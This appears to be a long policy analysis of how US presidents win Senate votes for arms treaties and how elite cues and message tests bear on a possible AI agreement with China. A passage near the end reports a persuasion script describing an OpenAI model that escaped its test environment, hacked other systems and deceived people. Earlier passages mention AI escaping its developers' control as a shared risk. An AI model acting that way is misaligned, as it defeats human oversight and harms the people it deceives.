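| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | Weapons Nixon already wanted, and a promise about the next treaty |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | None | A promise of faster growth in defense funding |
| Test ban, 1996 | Clinton | 48–51 | A program to maintain warheads without tests |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | 95–0 | Nothing significant |
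| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | More than $85 billion for the weapons complex, and binding conditions |

The article by Kreps and colleagues dates the Moscow Treaty to 2001 and gives New START's vote as 71–24, but Senate records support the figures in the table.

### How far to trust the model

Kreps and colleagues compare SALT II with SALT I and New START with the Moscow Treaty, and in each pair the Democratic president made larger concessions to seek ratification. But the circumstances also differed. Soviet behavior alarmed senators more in 1979 than in 1972, and Russia had invaded Georgia two years before Obama signed New START. The Moscow Treaty also contained no new inspection rules for senators to criticize.

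The hawks in these pairs were all Republicans and the doves all Democrats, so the cases cannot show whether senators doubted the president's judgment or just wanted the other party to fail. The model cannot separate these motives either. Kreps and colleagues point out that in the model, a senator with a partisan grudge behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator without one.

START II, a treaty outside the two pairs, offers a partial test. George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993, just before he left office, to cut long-range weapons further. A Republican Senate approved it 87 to 4 in 1996, although Clinton was by then president and would share the credit. Three years later Republicans defeated the test ban, which Clinton had signed himself. This suggests that who negotiated a treaty matters, apart from who is president when the Senate votes. But Republicans could also claim START II as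 their own party's achievement, and its terms were good for the United States.

The endorsers in the case studies fit the model imperfectly. In the model, an endorsement is most useful when the endorser is more hawkish than the pivotal senator, but the voting scores that Kreps and colleagues use place Nunn slightly to the dovish side. Kyl was hawkish enough, but he took the concessions he could get and still opposed the treaty.

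Polarization increases what a dovish president must give up to win ratification. In the example above, the president gives up 0.02 for a safe treaty when the other party values a defeat at 0.05. If it values a defeat at 0.07, the president must give up 0.04. That is more than the 0.03 the president gains, so the deal collapses even though the rival would have complied and both parties' security would have improved. Kerry made the same point in 2010 when he said that 70 votes were "yesterday's 95." Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to respond by avoiding the Senate and using executive agreements.

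Voters rarely notice arms treaties or the side payments made to ratify them. In a Pew survey in December 2010, most Americans supported New START, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. They are even less likely to hear about a side payment. That may be why Democrats keep their reputation as doves even when they spend more on weapons than they planned.

### What a president could offer for an AI agreement

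No president has yet had to trade concessions for Senate votes on an AI agreement, so any list of possible concessions is an extrapolation from the nuclear cases. In those cases, presidents gave hawks more of something they valued for national security, in an area the treaty didn't restrict. Kreps and colleagues think unrelated favors would look unseemly and make it harder for the endorser to argue that the deal is safe, so a senator who backed a cap on AI training in return for a highway would convince few colleagues.

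Several concessions would appeal to hawks without weakening the agreement. More money for intelligence on Chinese data centers would make cheating easier to catch. Better protection of American AI models against theft would stop China from getting around a cap by stealing what it had agreed not to build. Hawks would also welcome more ships, missile defenses and conventional munitions, which would not undermine a limit on AI, though China might react to them.

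Compensating hawks with more AI development could defeat the agreement's purpose. The formula above treats one country's gain in security as the other's loss, and it leaves out dangers that both countries share, such as a system that escapes its developers' control. Suppose that danger grows with the two countries' combined effort, which the treaty in the example cuts from 0.25 to 0.20. If the president wins over hawks by putting the American 0.03 back into AI projects that the agreement does not cover, three-fifths of the reduction disappears. If China does the same with its 0.02, the rest disappears too. Military strength would be back in balance, but a dangerous accident would be as likely as before the treaty.

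Which concessions a president can safely offer hawks depends on what the agreement limits. If the two countries promised to keep humans in control of weapons, a president could safely offer more AI for logistics or for tracking missiles. If they capped training, exempting military models would defeat the purpose, because a secret military system could escape control too. Offering more chips and data centers would be nearly as bad, since they would let either country break the cap faster if it decided to. Under a verified halt, any useful concession would have to come from outside AI.

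The rival government may also object to what a president offers hawks. The model leaves out this reaction, and the Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. But China might object to tighter controls on chip exports, which many American hawks would want, or to more weapons for Taiwan. Either could lead China to reject the agreement.

Finding an endorser would also be harder. The model assumes that the president and the endorser both know whether the rival will comply. With AI, neither may know, because the hardest facts to establish are what a rival's computers are doing and how dangerous the next system will be. Colleagues learn little from the endorsement of a senator who is guessing, whatever the president conceded to get it. AI companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge, and they would lobby against limits they disliked.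 Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups get involved in arms control, while many fight over trade, so a president has more people to satisfy on a trade deal. In that respect, a cap on training would be more like a trade deal than a missile treaty.

Side payments of this kind are also aimed at hawks, and a new submarine would not satisfy a nationalist who objects to foreign officials supervising American companies. The Senate's 2010 conditions on New START offer one model for addressing that objection. New START set up a joint commission to settle questions about the treaty, and the Senate required the president to consult its Foreign Relations Committee before the commission considered certain new measures, so that the commission could not quietly amend the treaty. A similar condition might reassure nationalists about an AI agreement, but it would also slow updates to technical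 limits, which would need revising far more often than warhead limits.

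## When voters follow their leaders on foreign policy and AI

Few voters will read an AI agreement, and many will judge it by which politicians support or oppose it. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a signal from a politician or other trusted figure that people use to decide what they think. The hawk's advantage is a special case in which the cue carries extra weight because people didn't expect it from that person. Most cues are more ordinary, as when a Republican supports something after hearing that Donald Trump does.

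Researchers disagree about what voters learn from a cue. Some think voters treat it as evidence about the policy, in which case a retired general or an economist could supply the same evidence. Others think voters use it to learn which side their party is on, in which case the cue has to come from their own party's politicians.

### How far Republicans follow Trump

Trump has taken both conservative and liberal positions, which lets researchers separate loyalty to him from loyalty to conservative ideas. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) showed people real statements in which he took a conservative or a liberal position. Those most likely to accept his position, whichever it was, knew little about politics, identified strongly as Republicans, approved of Trump, or called themselves conservatives. The last group is surprising, since self-described conservatives should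 have been the first to notice a liberal policy. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty shapes opinion more than principle does.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, a later experiment built on their design, found that Republicans were less willing to follow Trump to a liberal position on issues they personally cared about. On those issues, a conservative cue from him had more effect than usual. The Republicans who care most about China, whom a president would most need to reassure about limits on AI, may therefore be the hardest for him to persuade.

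Other Republicans seem to have little power to stop Trump from swaying their party's voters. *Voters follow their leaders despite what other party elites say and do* (Agadjanian 2020) describes a survey experiment with nearly 2,500 Americans in early 2018. Republicans read about an invented infrastructure bill with liberal contents, and half learned that Trump endorsed it. Within each half, some also learned that Republicans in Congress opposed the bill, some read extra details chosen to put conservatives off, and the rest read neither. Trump's endorsement raised support by about the same amount in all three cases. The extra details did not weaken its effect even among Republicans who disliked big government. Democrats who read about a conservative trade bill followed Barack Obama in a similar way, though opposition from Democrats in Congress did reduce his influence.

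Something similar happened outside the laboratory. In April 2018, 35 percent of Republicans opposed withdrawing American troops from Syria and 31 percent supported it. Trump ordered a withdrawal in December, and within days 55 percent supported it and 28 percent opposed it. Most Republican senators criticized the decision over the next month, but a poll taken afterward still found 56 percent of Republicans in favor and 27 percent against.

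Syria also shows that a president can win over voters without winning over the Senate. Republican senators rebuked Trump even though most of their own voters had come to support him. A president who signed a binding AI agreement could likewise have public support but too few Senate votes. He would also be asking for more than Trump did over Syria, because a cap on AI training would restrict American companies, while bringing troops home restricts nobody in the United States.

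Cues have weaker effects on what people do than on what they tell pollsters. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Larsen, Ryan and colleagues spent $100,000 in October 2021 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump speaking about the COVID-19 vaccine on Fox News. They estimate that the advertisements led to 103 additional vaccinations in the average county that received them, or about 104,000 in all, at roughly a dollar each. But the estimate is so uncertain that chance could explain it. Trump's endorsement can also repel people. *Endorsements vs. information*, also on vaccines, found that it polarized responses, while information from experts rarely did. An AI treaty would need Democratic votes as well as Republican ones, so an endorsement that gains support in one party could lose support in the other.

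### Which issues a cue can move

*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) is the most useful guide to where cues work. It reports nine experiments on foreign policy questions, all in the same format, from a 2012 national survey of about 2,000 people. Everyone read a short background description, and a control group read nothing more. The other three groups also read an argument that some experts in both parties accepted, attributed to unnamed experts, Democratic experts or Republican experts. All three read the same argument, so any difference between them came from the label.

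Guisinger and Saunders expected the results to depend on opinion in the control group. Where many people disagreed with the experts or had no opinion, and the parties were close together, any messenger should persuade people. Where the parties had already split, only a messenger from a person's own party should. The figures for Republicans on four of the nine issues show this pattern.

| Experts' view | No message | Unnamed experts | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
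|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't retaliate against China over its currency | 8% | 24% | 26% | 28% |
| Use the World Trade Organization's dispute system more | 13% | 36% | 36% | 47% |
| Let an international tribunal's rulings bind U.S. citizens and companies | 17% | 21% | 18% | 25% |
| Limit greenhouse gases through "cap and trade" | 18% | 18% | 18% | 29% |

Each figure is the estimated share of Republicans who agreed with the experts. The first row is encouraging for anyone who wants an agreement with Beijing. The experts' advice on China's currency was conciliatory, yet it persuaded Republicans almost equally well whoever gave it. The share who wanted to retaliate fell from 68 percent to between 43 and 47 percent. But these results date from 2012, before tariffs on China became Trump's signature policy, and a similar message might now reach people who have already chosen a side.

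The third row comes closest to what nationalists dislike about AI agreements, because it concerns foreign rulings over American companies. None of the messages changed Republicans' answers by more than chance could explain. Only half as many people answered that question, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, but the row gives no evidence that hearing from a Republican expert was enough to change their minds.

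Only Republican experts changed Republicans' views on cap and trade, a system of tradable pollution permits. Learning that these experts favored the policy raised support among Republicans by 11 points. It also lowered support by 11 points among Democrats, most of whom had liked the policy, and so canceled the gain.

Fewer results concern solar geoengineering, an unfamiliar technology that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Like advanced AI, it could affect every country if one used it. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party more than one from the other, by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. Their support for the technology was only about 0.4 points higher when the messenger was Republican, which suggests that sharing a party increases trust in the messenger more than support for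 the message.

### What people think without a cue

Voters also listen to each other. In *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017) argue that the public does not merely repeat what politicians tell it. They point to the 2014 Gaza war, when Democratic voters were divided even though both parties in Washington backed Israel.

The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes five experiments run between 2014 and 2016 on about 4,500 adults. Each person read an invented newspaper article about a policy, such as sending more forces to Asia in response to China. The researchers randomly varied what people were told about the views of each party's politicians and, separately, of other people taking the survey. The effects of the politicians' views changed from issue to issue, but hearing that most other respondents supported a policy consistently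 raised support for it, and hearing that most opposed it consistently lowered support. Trump voters cared much less than others about what party elites in Washington thought.

People's existing beliefs about military force and America's role in the world mattered more than either kind of cue. A hawk who reads that other Americans like an AI agreement will probably still judge it by hawkish standards. But a poll showing that most Republicans want limits on AI could persuade some Republicans, which is one reason advocacy groups publish polls.

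The finding about Trump voters does not contradict Agadjanian's. People who distrust the party establishment can still follow one leader who attacks it.

Arguments also influence voters, even when their leader takes the other side. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), using 24 policy issues and 48 messages. More than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden took part in September 2021. Before giving an opinion, each participant saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. The argument had about the same effect on participants who were shown that their leader disagreed with it as on those who were not.

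MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) gives the example of waterboarding, which Trump had defended. Trump voters who read that the technique rarely produced reliable intelligence moved toward opposing it, whether or not they also read his view. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data and got the same results.

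Trump's position often had more influence than the arguments did. In a hypothetical case where his opposition lowers Republican support for an AI agreement by 10 points and a good argument raises it by 4, support among Republicans who encounter both falls by 6 points, even though the argument worked. Advocates would do better to make their argument before he takes a position. The experiment also left out conservative media, which would normally supply reasons for Trump's view.

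Warnings about the threat from China shift opinion in both parties, though in a direction that may not help build support for international limits on AI. For *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023. Some read a summary of intelligence warnings about China's military, spying and trade practices, attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated four policies: more military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and aid to strategic industries.

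Yeung and Xu estimated the effect on support for each combination of party, messenger and policy, and all 24 estimates were positive. One strong Democrat who read the Trump version had little faith in Trump's administration but believed the report anyway. A similar experiment in 2019 found that a warning from Trump moved Republicans much more than Democrats. Yeung and Xu think the messenger matters less now because the parties have come to agree that China is a threat.

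They did not ask about any form of cooperation, so an advocate who opens with the danger from China knows only that this makes people more hawkish. Less scientific exchange would be a poor start for two governments that want to compare how they test AI.

### Where AI stands now

Early on, it seemed that voters might listen to any credible messenger on AI. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of legislators, found broad support in both parties for early AI policy, including some fairly contentious kinds of regulation. It attributed this support to the newness of the subject, on which there were no established party positions or settled coalitions. Many voters still see little difference between the parties on AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, respondents answered "about the same" most often on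 AI regulation (24 percent).

Opinions of AI companies may be dividing along party lines. According to The Washington Times (2026), Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of the companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans thought much better of them than Democrats did. Axios (2026), reporting on the same survey, found that 44 percent of Republicans had become more positive about AI in the past year, against 35 percent of Democrats. It suggested that Trump's enthusiasm might be reassuring his party. The survey cannot establish this, because Democrats also tend to be younger and worry more about entry-level jobs, which could explain the gap. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found no gap in general worry but a difference over regulation. Neither party trusted China to oversee the technology.

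Compared with the issues Guisinger and Saunders studied, AI would fall somewhere between China's currency and cap and trade in how far it divides the parties, and would be moving toward cap and trade. If so, neutral experts still have some influence with Republicans but will have less as the parties move apart.

### The split on the right

Republican politicians and activists disagree on AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", wanted to let the private sector "cook". Kratsios and Trump also oppose binding limits. Kratsios rejects global governance of AI, and Trump refuses to go beyond a dialogue and a hotline with China.

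Other Republicans want government to do more about AI. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported that Florida governor Ron DeSantis had opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws and had tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights." In Utah, the Trump administration told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that having no regulation is best.

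The case for outright prohibition has an audience at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting where Trump-supporting nationalists mix with officials from his administration. About 1,200 people registered for the September 2025 conference. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, spoke there and published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He argued that superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate, and called the industry "aggressively globalist." He asked for a worldwide shutdown, enforced by strict regulations and treaties.

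The speech was unusual because it defended a global ban in the language nationalists use against global bodies. Miller thought it went well, judging by the questions and the interest from conservative media. Joe Allen of *War Room*, the show run by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, interviewed him. Allen had recently interviewed Nate Soares, who also warns that AI could wipe out humanity. At the same conference, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri spoke about AI and unemployment, Mike Benz about censorship, and Rachel Bovard about transhumanism, the ambition to remake human beings through technology.

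These people all criticize the AI industry, but they don't share a policy. A treaty capping AI training would address Miller's fear. It might also slow the job losses that worry Hawley, but it would do nothing about censorship. DeSantis is defending the right of states to regulate without interference from Washington, so he may not want rules agreed with Beijing. Of the people named here, only Miller argued for treaties in the speeches and interviews described above. Counting every conservative critic of the AI industry as a supporter of international limits would greatly exaggerate support for them.

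Miller's approach also risks losing support within the AI safety community. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the text, was confused that a speech about building a coalition had attacked much of that community. Miller replied that people building superintelligence needed to face moral stigma, and that technical safety work was often a cover for the companies.

### What a divided party predicts

In the standard account of public opinion, voters follow their leaders when the leaders agree, and divide by party when the leaders do. The effect of a split within one party is harder to predict, but Agadjanian's results suggest that Republican voters would mostly side with Trump. As long as he resists limits on AI, Hawley and Bannon are unlikely to turn the party's voters against him on the issue. If he came to support limits, he would probably not lose many voters to critics in Congress either.

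This may not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, Agadjanian tested opposition from members of Congress, not from a popular broadcaster whose audience already distrusts Congress. Bannon may have more influence on such people than a senator does. Second, people other than politicians can give cues. Jost (2023), in *Armies and Influence*, reports that when people from the same party disagree, Americans defer to those with experience in respected institutions, even if that experience has little to do with the subject. A retired general who endorsed an AI agreement could therefore influence Republicans without knowing much about AI.

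Support based on loyalty to Trump can also vanish. Republicans who accept a limit because he signed it would presumably drop it if he turned against it, and he cannot be counted on to agree with the next Democratic president.

### A poll with the president's name in it

The best-known evidence that Republicans would accept such limits comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants compulsory testing of advanced AI. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10. In the headline question, pollsters told them that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release. Seventy-seven percent supported the plan and 12 percent opposed it.

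Nobody in the survey saw the plan without Trump's name. The result therefore cannot show how much of the support came from the plan and how much from him. Other questions in the same poll offer a partial check, because they did not mention him:

- About 85 percent supported independent audits of advanced AI companies.
- 81 percent said the government should have the power to delay a dangerous system's release.
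- 71 percent preferred testing required by law, against 17 percent for voluntary testing and 12 percent for no testing standards at all.

In these figures, Republicans support testing with or without Trump's backing. But if the pollsters asked the questions in the order they printed them, respondents had already read twice that Trump favored some kind of safeguard, which could have influenced their later answers.

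A June poll by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found a smaller majority of Republicans, 64 percent, in favor of a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The 13-point gap between the polls may reflect Trump's name, different wording, or just different samples.

The question on China matters more for international limits, but it is the weaker of the two. In its wording, Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" that would keep AI away from nuclear weapons and out of terrorists' hands, and America would set the global standard. Seventy-seven percent of the Republicans supported this and 9 percent opposed it. In the group's own announcement, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco summarized the result as support for Trump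 "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China."

That summary leaves out most of what respondents were agreeing to. Under the terms described, China accepts American rules, while the United States accepts no Chinese rules and American companies take on no obligations. No real agreement would look like this, and it is surprising that 23 percent did not agree to it. Respondents would probably answer very differently if asked about equal caps with Chinese inspectors in Texas, and they might also do so if reminded of the race with China.

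When two members of Trump's team appeared to disagree about AI, Republican voters did not favor the one who wanted less oversight. Asked to choose between Sacks's line about letting the private sector cook and Bessent's promise that "things stay safe," 71 percent chose Bessent and 12 percent chose Sacks. The wording may partly explain the gap, since Bessent's line is hard to dislike, as may the fact that he was in office while Sacks had left.

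No published experiment appears to have tested how Trump's support or opposition changes opinion of an AI agreement. The closest is a trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026. It measured how reflecting on aspects of their identity, such as economic identity, changed people's views on AI policy, but it did not include an endorsement by Trump. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could describe one agreement with reciprocal limits, attribute it at random to Trump, a Democrat or nobody, and include criticism from the right for half of each group.

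### If limits come to look left-wing

Voters could also come to associate AI limits with politicians other than Trump. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a leading figure on the American left, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would not bind other countries, but its aim overlaps heavily with what Miller had asked national conservatives to support a year earlier.

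The libertarian magazine *Reason* reacted early, warning in a November headline that Sanders's ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI." A Republican sponsor would have met the same objection to the bill's scope, though the headline does begin with Sanders's name. By then Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

Ma and Miles (2025) asked people about an invented free trade agreement and randomly varied which parties supported it. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement, and also when they learned that the other party supported it. A trade agreement is a reasonable stand-in for an AI agreement, since both bind American companies to terms negotiated with other countries. These results suggest that praise from Sanders could lower Republican support for an AI agreement even if no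 Republican had criticized it.

Other results show less backlash. Biden's warnings about China did not put Republicans off, and in 2012 Democratic experts persuaded Republicans on China's currency about as well as Republican experts did. Backlash seems to depend on whether people already see the issue as a fight between the parties, and many still don't see AI that way. Guisinger and Saunders point out that anyone who wants to stop an expert view from spreading "would do well to polarize it." They give the example of cap and trade, which began as a Republican idea.

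The study of how new issues become polarized lists four possible triggers: rival definitions of the problem, the policy tools people propose, who takes part, and which part of government handles it. The Sanders-Casar bill involves at least two of these, the policy tools and who takes part. Many conservatives dislike new federal departments whatever their purpose, and both sponsors are on the American left. Republicans would have less to object to in Casar's narrower ban. If Hawley or another conservative backed it first, Republican voters would at least hear about it from their own side.

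## What controlled tests of AI messages have found

A frame is a way of presenting a policy that stresses one consideration over others. An advocate could present a cap on AI training as a way to stop China from overtaking the United States, to keep companies from building something nobody can control, or to avoid an accidental war. A hawk may like one of these frames and reject another.

Survey experiments can show which message changes the most minds. If 50 percent of a control group that read only neutral facts support a treaty, compared with 55 percent of people who also read about accidental war, the message raised support by about 5 points, though chance could make this estimate too high or too low.

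Much of the recent research on AI messages measures whether people find a message convincing, not whether it changes their views. People tend to call an argument convincing when they already agree with it, so a message can score well without changing anyone's mind.

### How many people a test needs

Two groups will differ a little by chance even if the message does nothing. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of mistaking chance for an effect, and want an 80 percent probability of detecting an effect that is real. Those two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

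people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who support the policy and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. To tell 50 percent support from 55 percent, they need about 1,570 people in each group. A test with a control group and three message groups would need about 6,300 people.

| People in each group | Smallest difference the test can reliably detect |
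|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points |
| 500 | 9 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |
| 4,360 | 3 points |

To measure a message's effect on Republicans, the 1,570 people in each group must all be Republicans. Republicans make up roughly a third of American adults, so researchers would have to recruit about 4,700 people per group from the general public or survey only Republicans. Finding out whether a message works 5 points better on Republicans than on Democrats takes even more people, about 3,140 in each of four groups.

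Two informal tests of messages about international cooperation on advanced AI had 39 and 40 American participants. In one, people considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. In the other, they played a president deciding whether to strike China first after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise changed attitudes by more than chance could explain. But if each test split its participants evenly, it could reliably detect only differences of about 44 points or more, which no short message is likely to produce. Attitudes also had little room to rise, because participants on average rated the statement that no single country should have sole control above 6 on a 7-point scale.

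### An experiment on the arms race

The best-known test is eight years old. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans with money from Good Ventures, a foundation, and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other groups, of about 500 people, read one of three messages, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

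- The nationalist message said the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's program to the Manhattan Project.
- The warning said that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not understand, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of World War III.
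- The appeal to common humanity repeated the warning about accidents word for word, but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared the worst but thought researchers could "create AI for the good of the world."

Participants then responded to two statements. One said the United States should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the arms race. The other said it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

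| Group | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist message | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Warning | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the warning had a statistically significant effect, and only on military spending. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, reports that the warning reduced agreement by 27 percent. This is probably a relative fall in the average answer, which dropped by about 30 percent, from about 0.62 in the control group to 0.43 after the warning. It cannot mean 27 percentage points, since the share who agreed fell by only 3 points and the share who disagreed rose by 6. The average fell by about 0.2 on a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong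 agreement, and Zhang and Dafoe wrote in their summary that the warning "slightly decreases" support.

Even this small effect could be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe compared three messages with the control group on two statements, and if none of the messages had any effect, six comparisons would still produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The appeal to common humanity contained the same passage about accidents but did not reduce support for spending. That difference might be due to Musk's name, the mention of a world war, or chance.

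The other two messages may also have had some effect. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points. The nationalist message also contained little that was new, because everyone, including the control group, had just read about an arms race with China.

The two answers were almost unrelated, and that result is more useful to anyone seeking hawkish support. Their correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that people who favored one always opposed the other. Someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. Among people who read the warning, the correlation was −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, so a few more of them may have seen the two as alternatives. Nixon and Reagan both offered voters arms and agreements together,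 and Americans in 2018 apparently saw little contradiction in doing the same for AI. But the statement's examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards, which are much milder than a cap on training. Most participants had also never used anything like today's AI systems.

### What researchers have tested since

No published experiment appears to have repeated this comparison with a large sample and a treaty limiting AI. The nearest recent study tests how people choose between policies, not how they respond to messages. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. Each participant saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments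 or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety but no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese participants preferred national rules. People in most of the other countries preferred international rules. The overall preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than in policing or the workplace.

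For Americans as a whole, the word "international" neither helped nor hurt much. The proposals did not mention China, specify what the rules would limit or name anyone who would enforce them, so they left out most of what hawks and nationalists object to. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, but they measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and government responsibility, which would not identify a hawk. People who wanted their country to work with others even if it lost some sovereignty did have a stronger preference for international rules, so nationalists may well be less keen on them than the average American.

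Two organizations tested messages in 2026 with more attention to conservatives. The first was the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life and had campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, concentrating on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026) reports the results and names no outside funder. Participants rated quotations from well-known people without being told who said them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI developers must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man." Only 35 percent agreed with David Sacks that the country must do everything it can "to help our companies win," and 21 percent disagreed.

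These figures cover all voters, not just conservatives, and they measure agreement with a quotation rather than whether reading it changed anyone's view of a policy. The Pope's sentence is also much easier to agree with than Sacks's, which calls for cutting red tape and building more infrastructure and does not mention China.

The survey also included a randomized experiment. Each participant heard about a Republican or Democratic candidate for the local House seat who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Trump voters strongly favored Republican candidates who supported liability. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, conservative voters turned against Republicans who wanted to limit state regulation, while in Democratic-leaning states they favored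 such candidates. Toscano and Stone warn readers to be skeptical of people's reports about changing their vote. The experiment shows that Trump's voters can dislike an AI policy he supports, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a treaty, because none of the three positions involved another country.

In May 2026 the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov surveyed 1,000 people. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 90 percent of Trump voters and 79 percent of Harris voters supported a White House proposal to vet AI systems. The two groups were about equally supportive on questions about testing that didn't mention the White House. But those questions also asked about different things, so this survey, like the poll that named Trump, cannot isolate the effect of the label.

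The second organization, Engagious, runs dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. In July and August 2026 it tested scripts on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client, give the number of participants or mention a control group.

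The first script based its case for worrying about catastrophic risks on warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and the firm reports that it had "a sizable persuasive effect." That is plausible, since a real event makes it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction. But the firm also changed other parts of the script, and the participants may have differed between rounds, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the incident.

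Conservatives in these groups accepted regulation grudgingly. They preferred specific measures, such as government tests and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, to "more regulation" in general. They worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that U.S. regulation would leave China unrestricted, and Engagious reports that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This is the tests' most direct evidence of how conservatives see an AI treaty, but it could rest on a handful of people. A follow-up experiment could tell one group of Republicans that regulation at home leaves China free and another that a treaty would bind both countries, then compare their support for the treaty.

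### When opponents answer back

Most message tests present an advocate's case without a rebuttal, but in a Senate debate over a treaty, opponents would reply within hours. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using local disputes such as a plan for urban growth. They found that an argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it, and that strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out. An argument that gains 5 points on its own may therefore gain nothing once hawks reply that China will cheat, unless the advocate has an equally strong answer.

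Engagious did test a script for the other side, but it was weak. By the firm's account, the script promised miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, and described AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants did not believe much of it. The account does not mention the race with China, the opposing argument hawks would be most likely to use.

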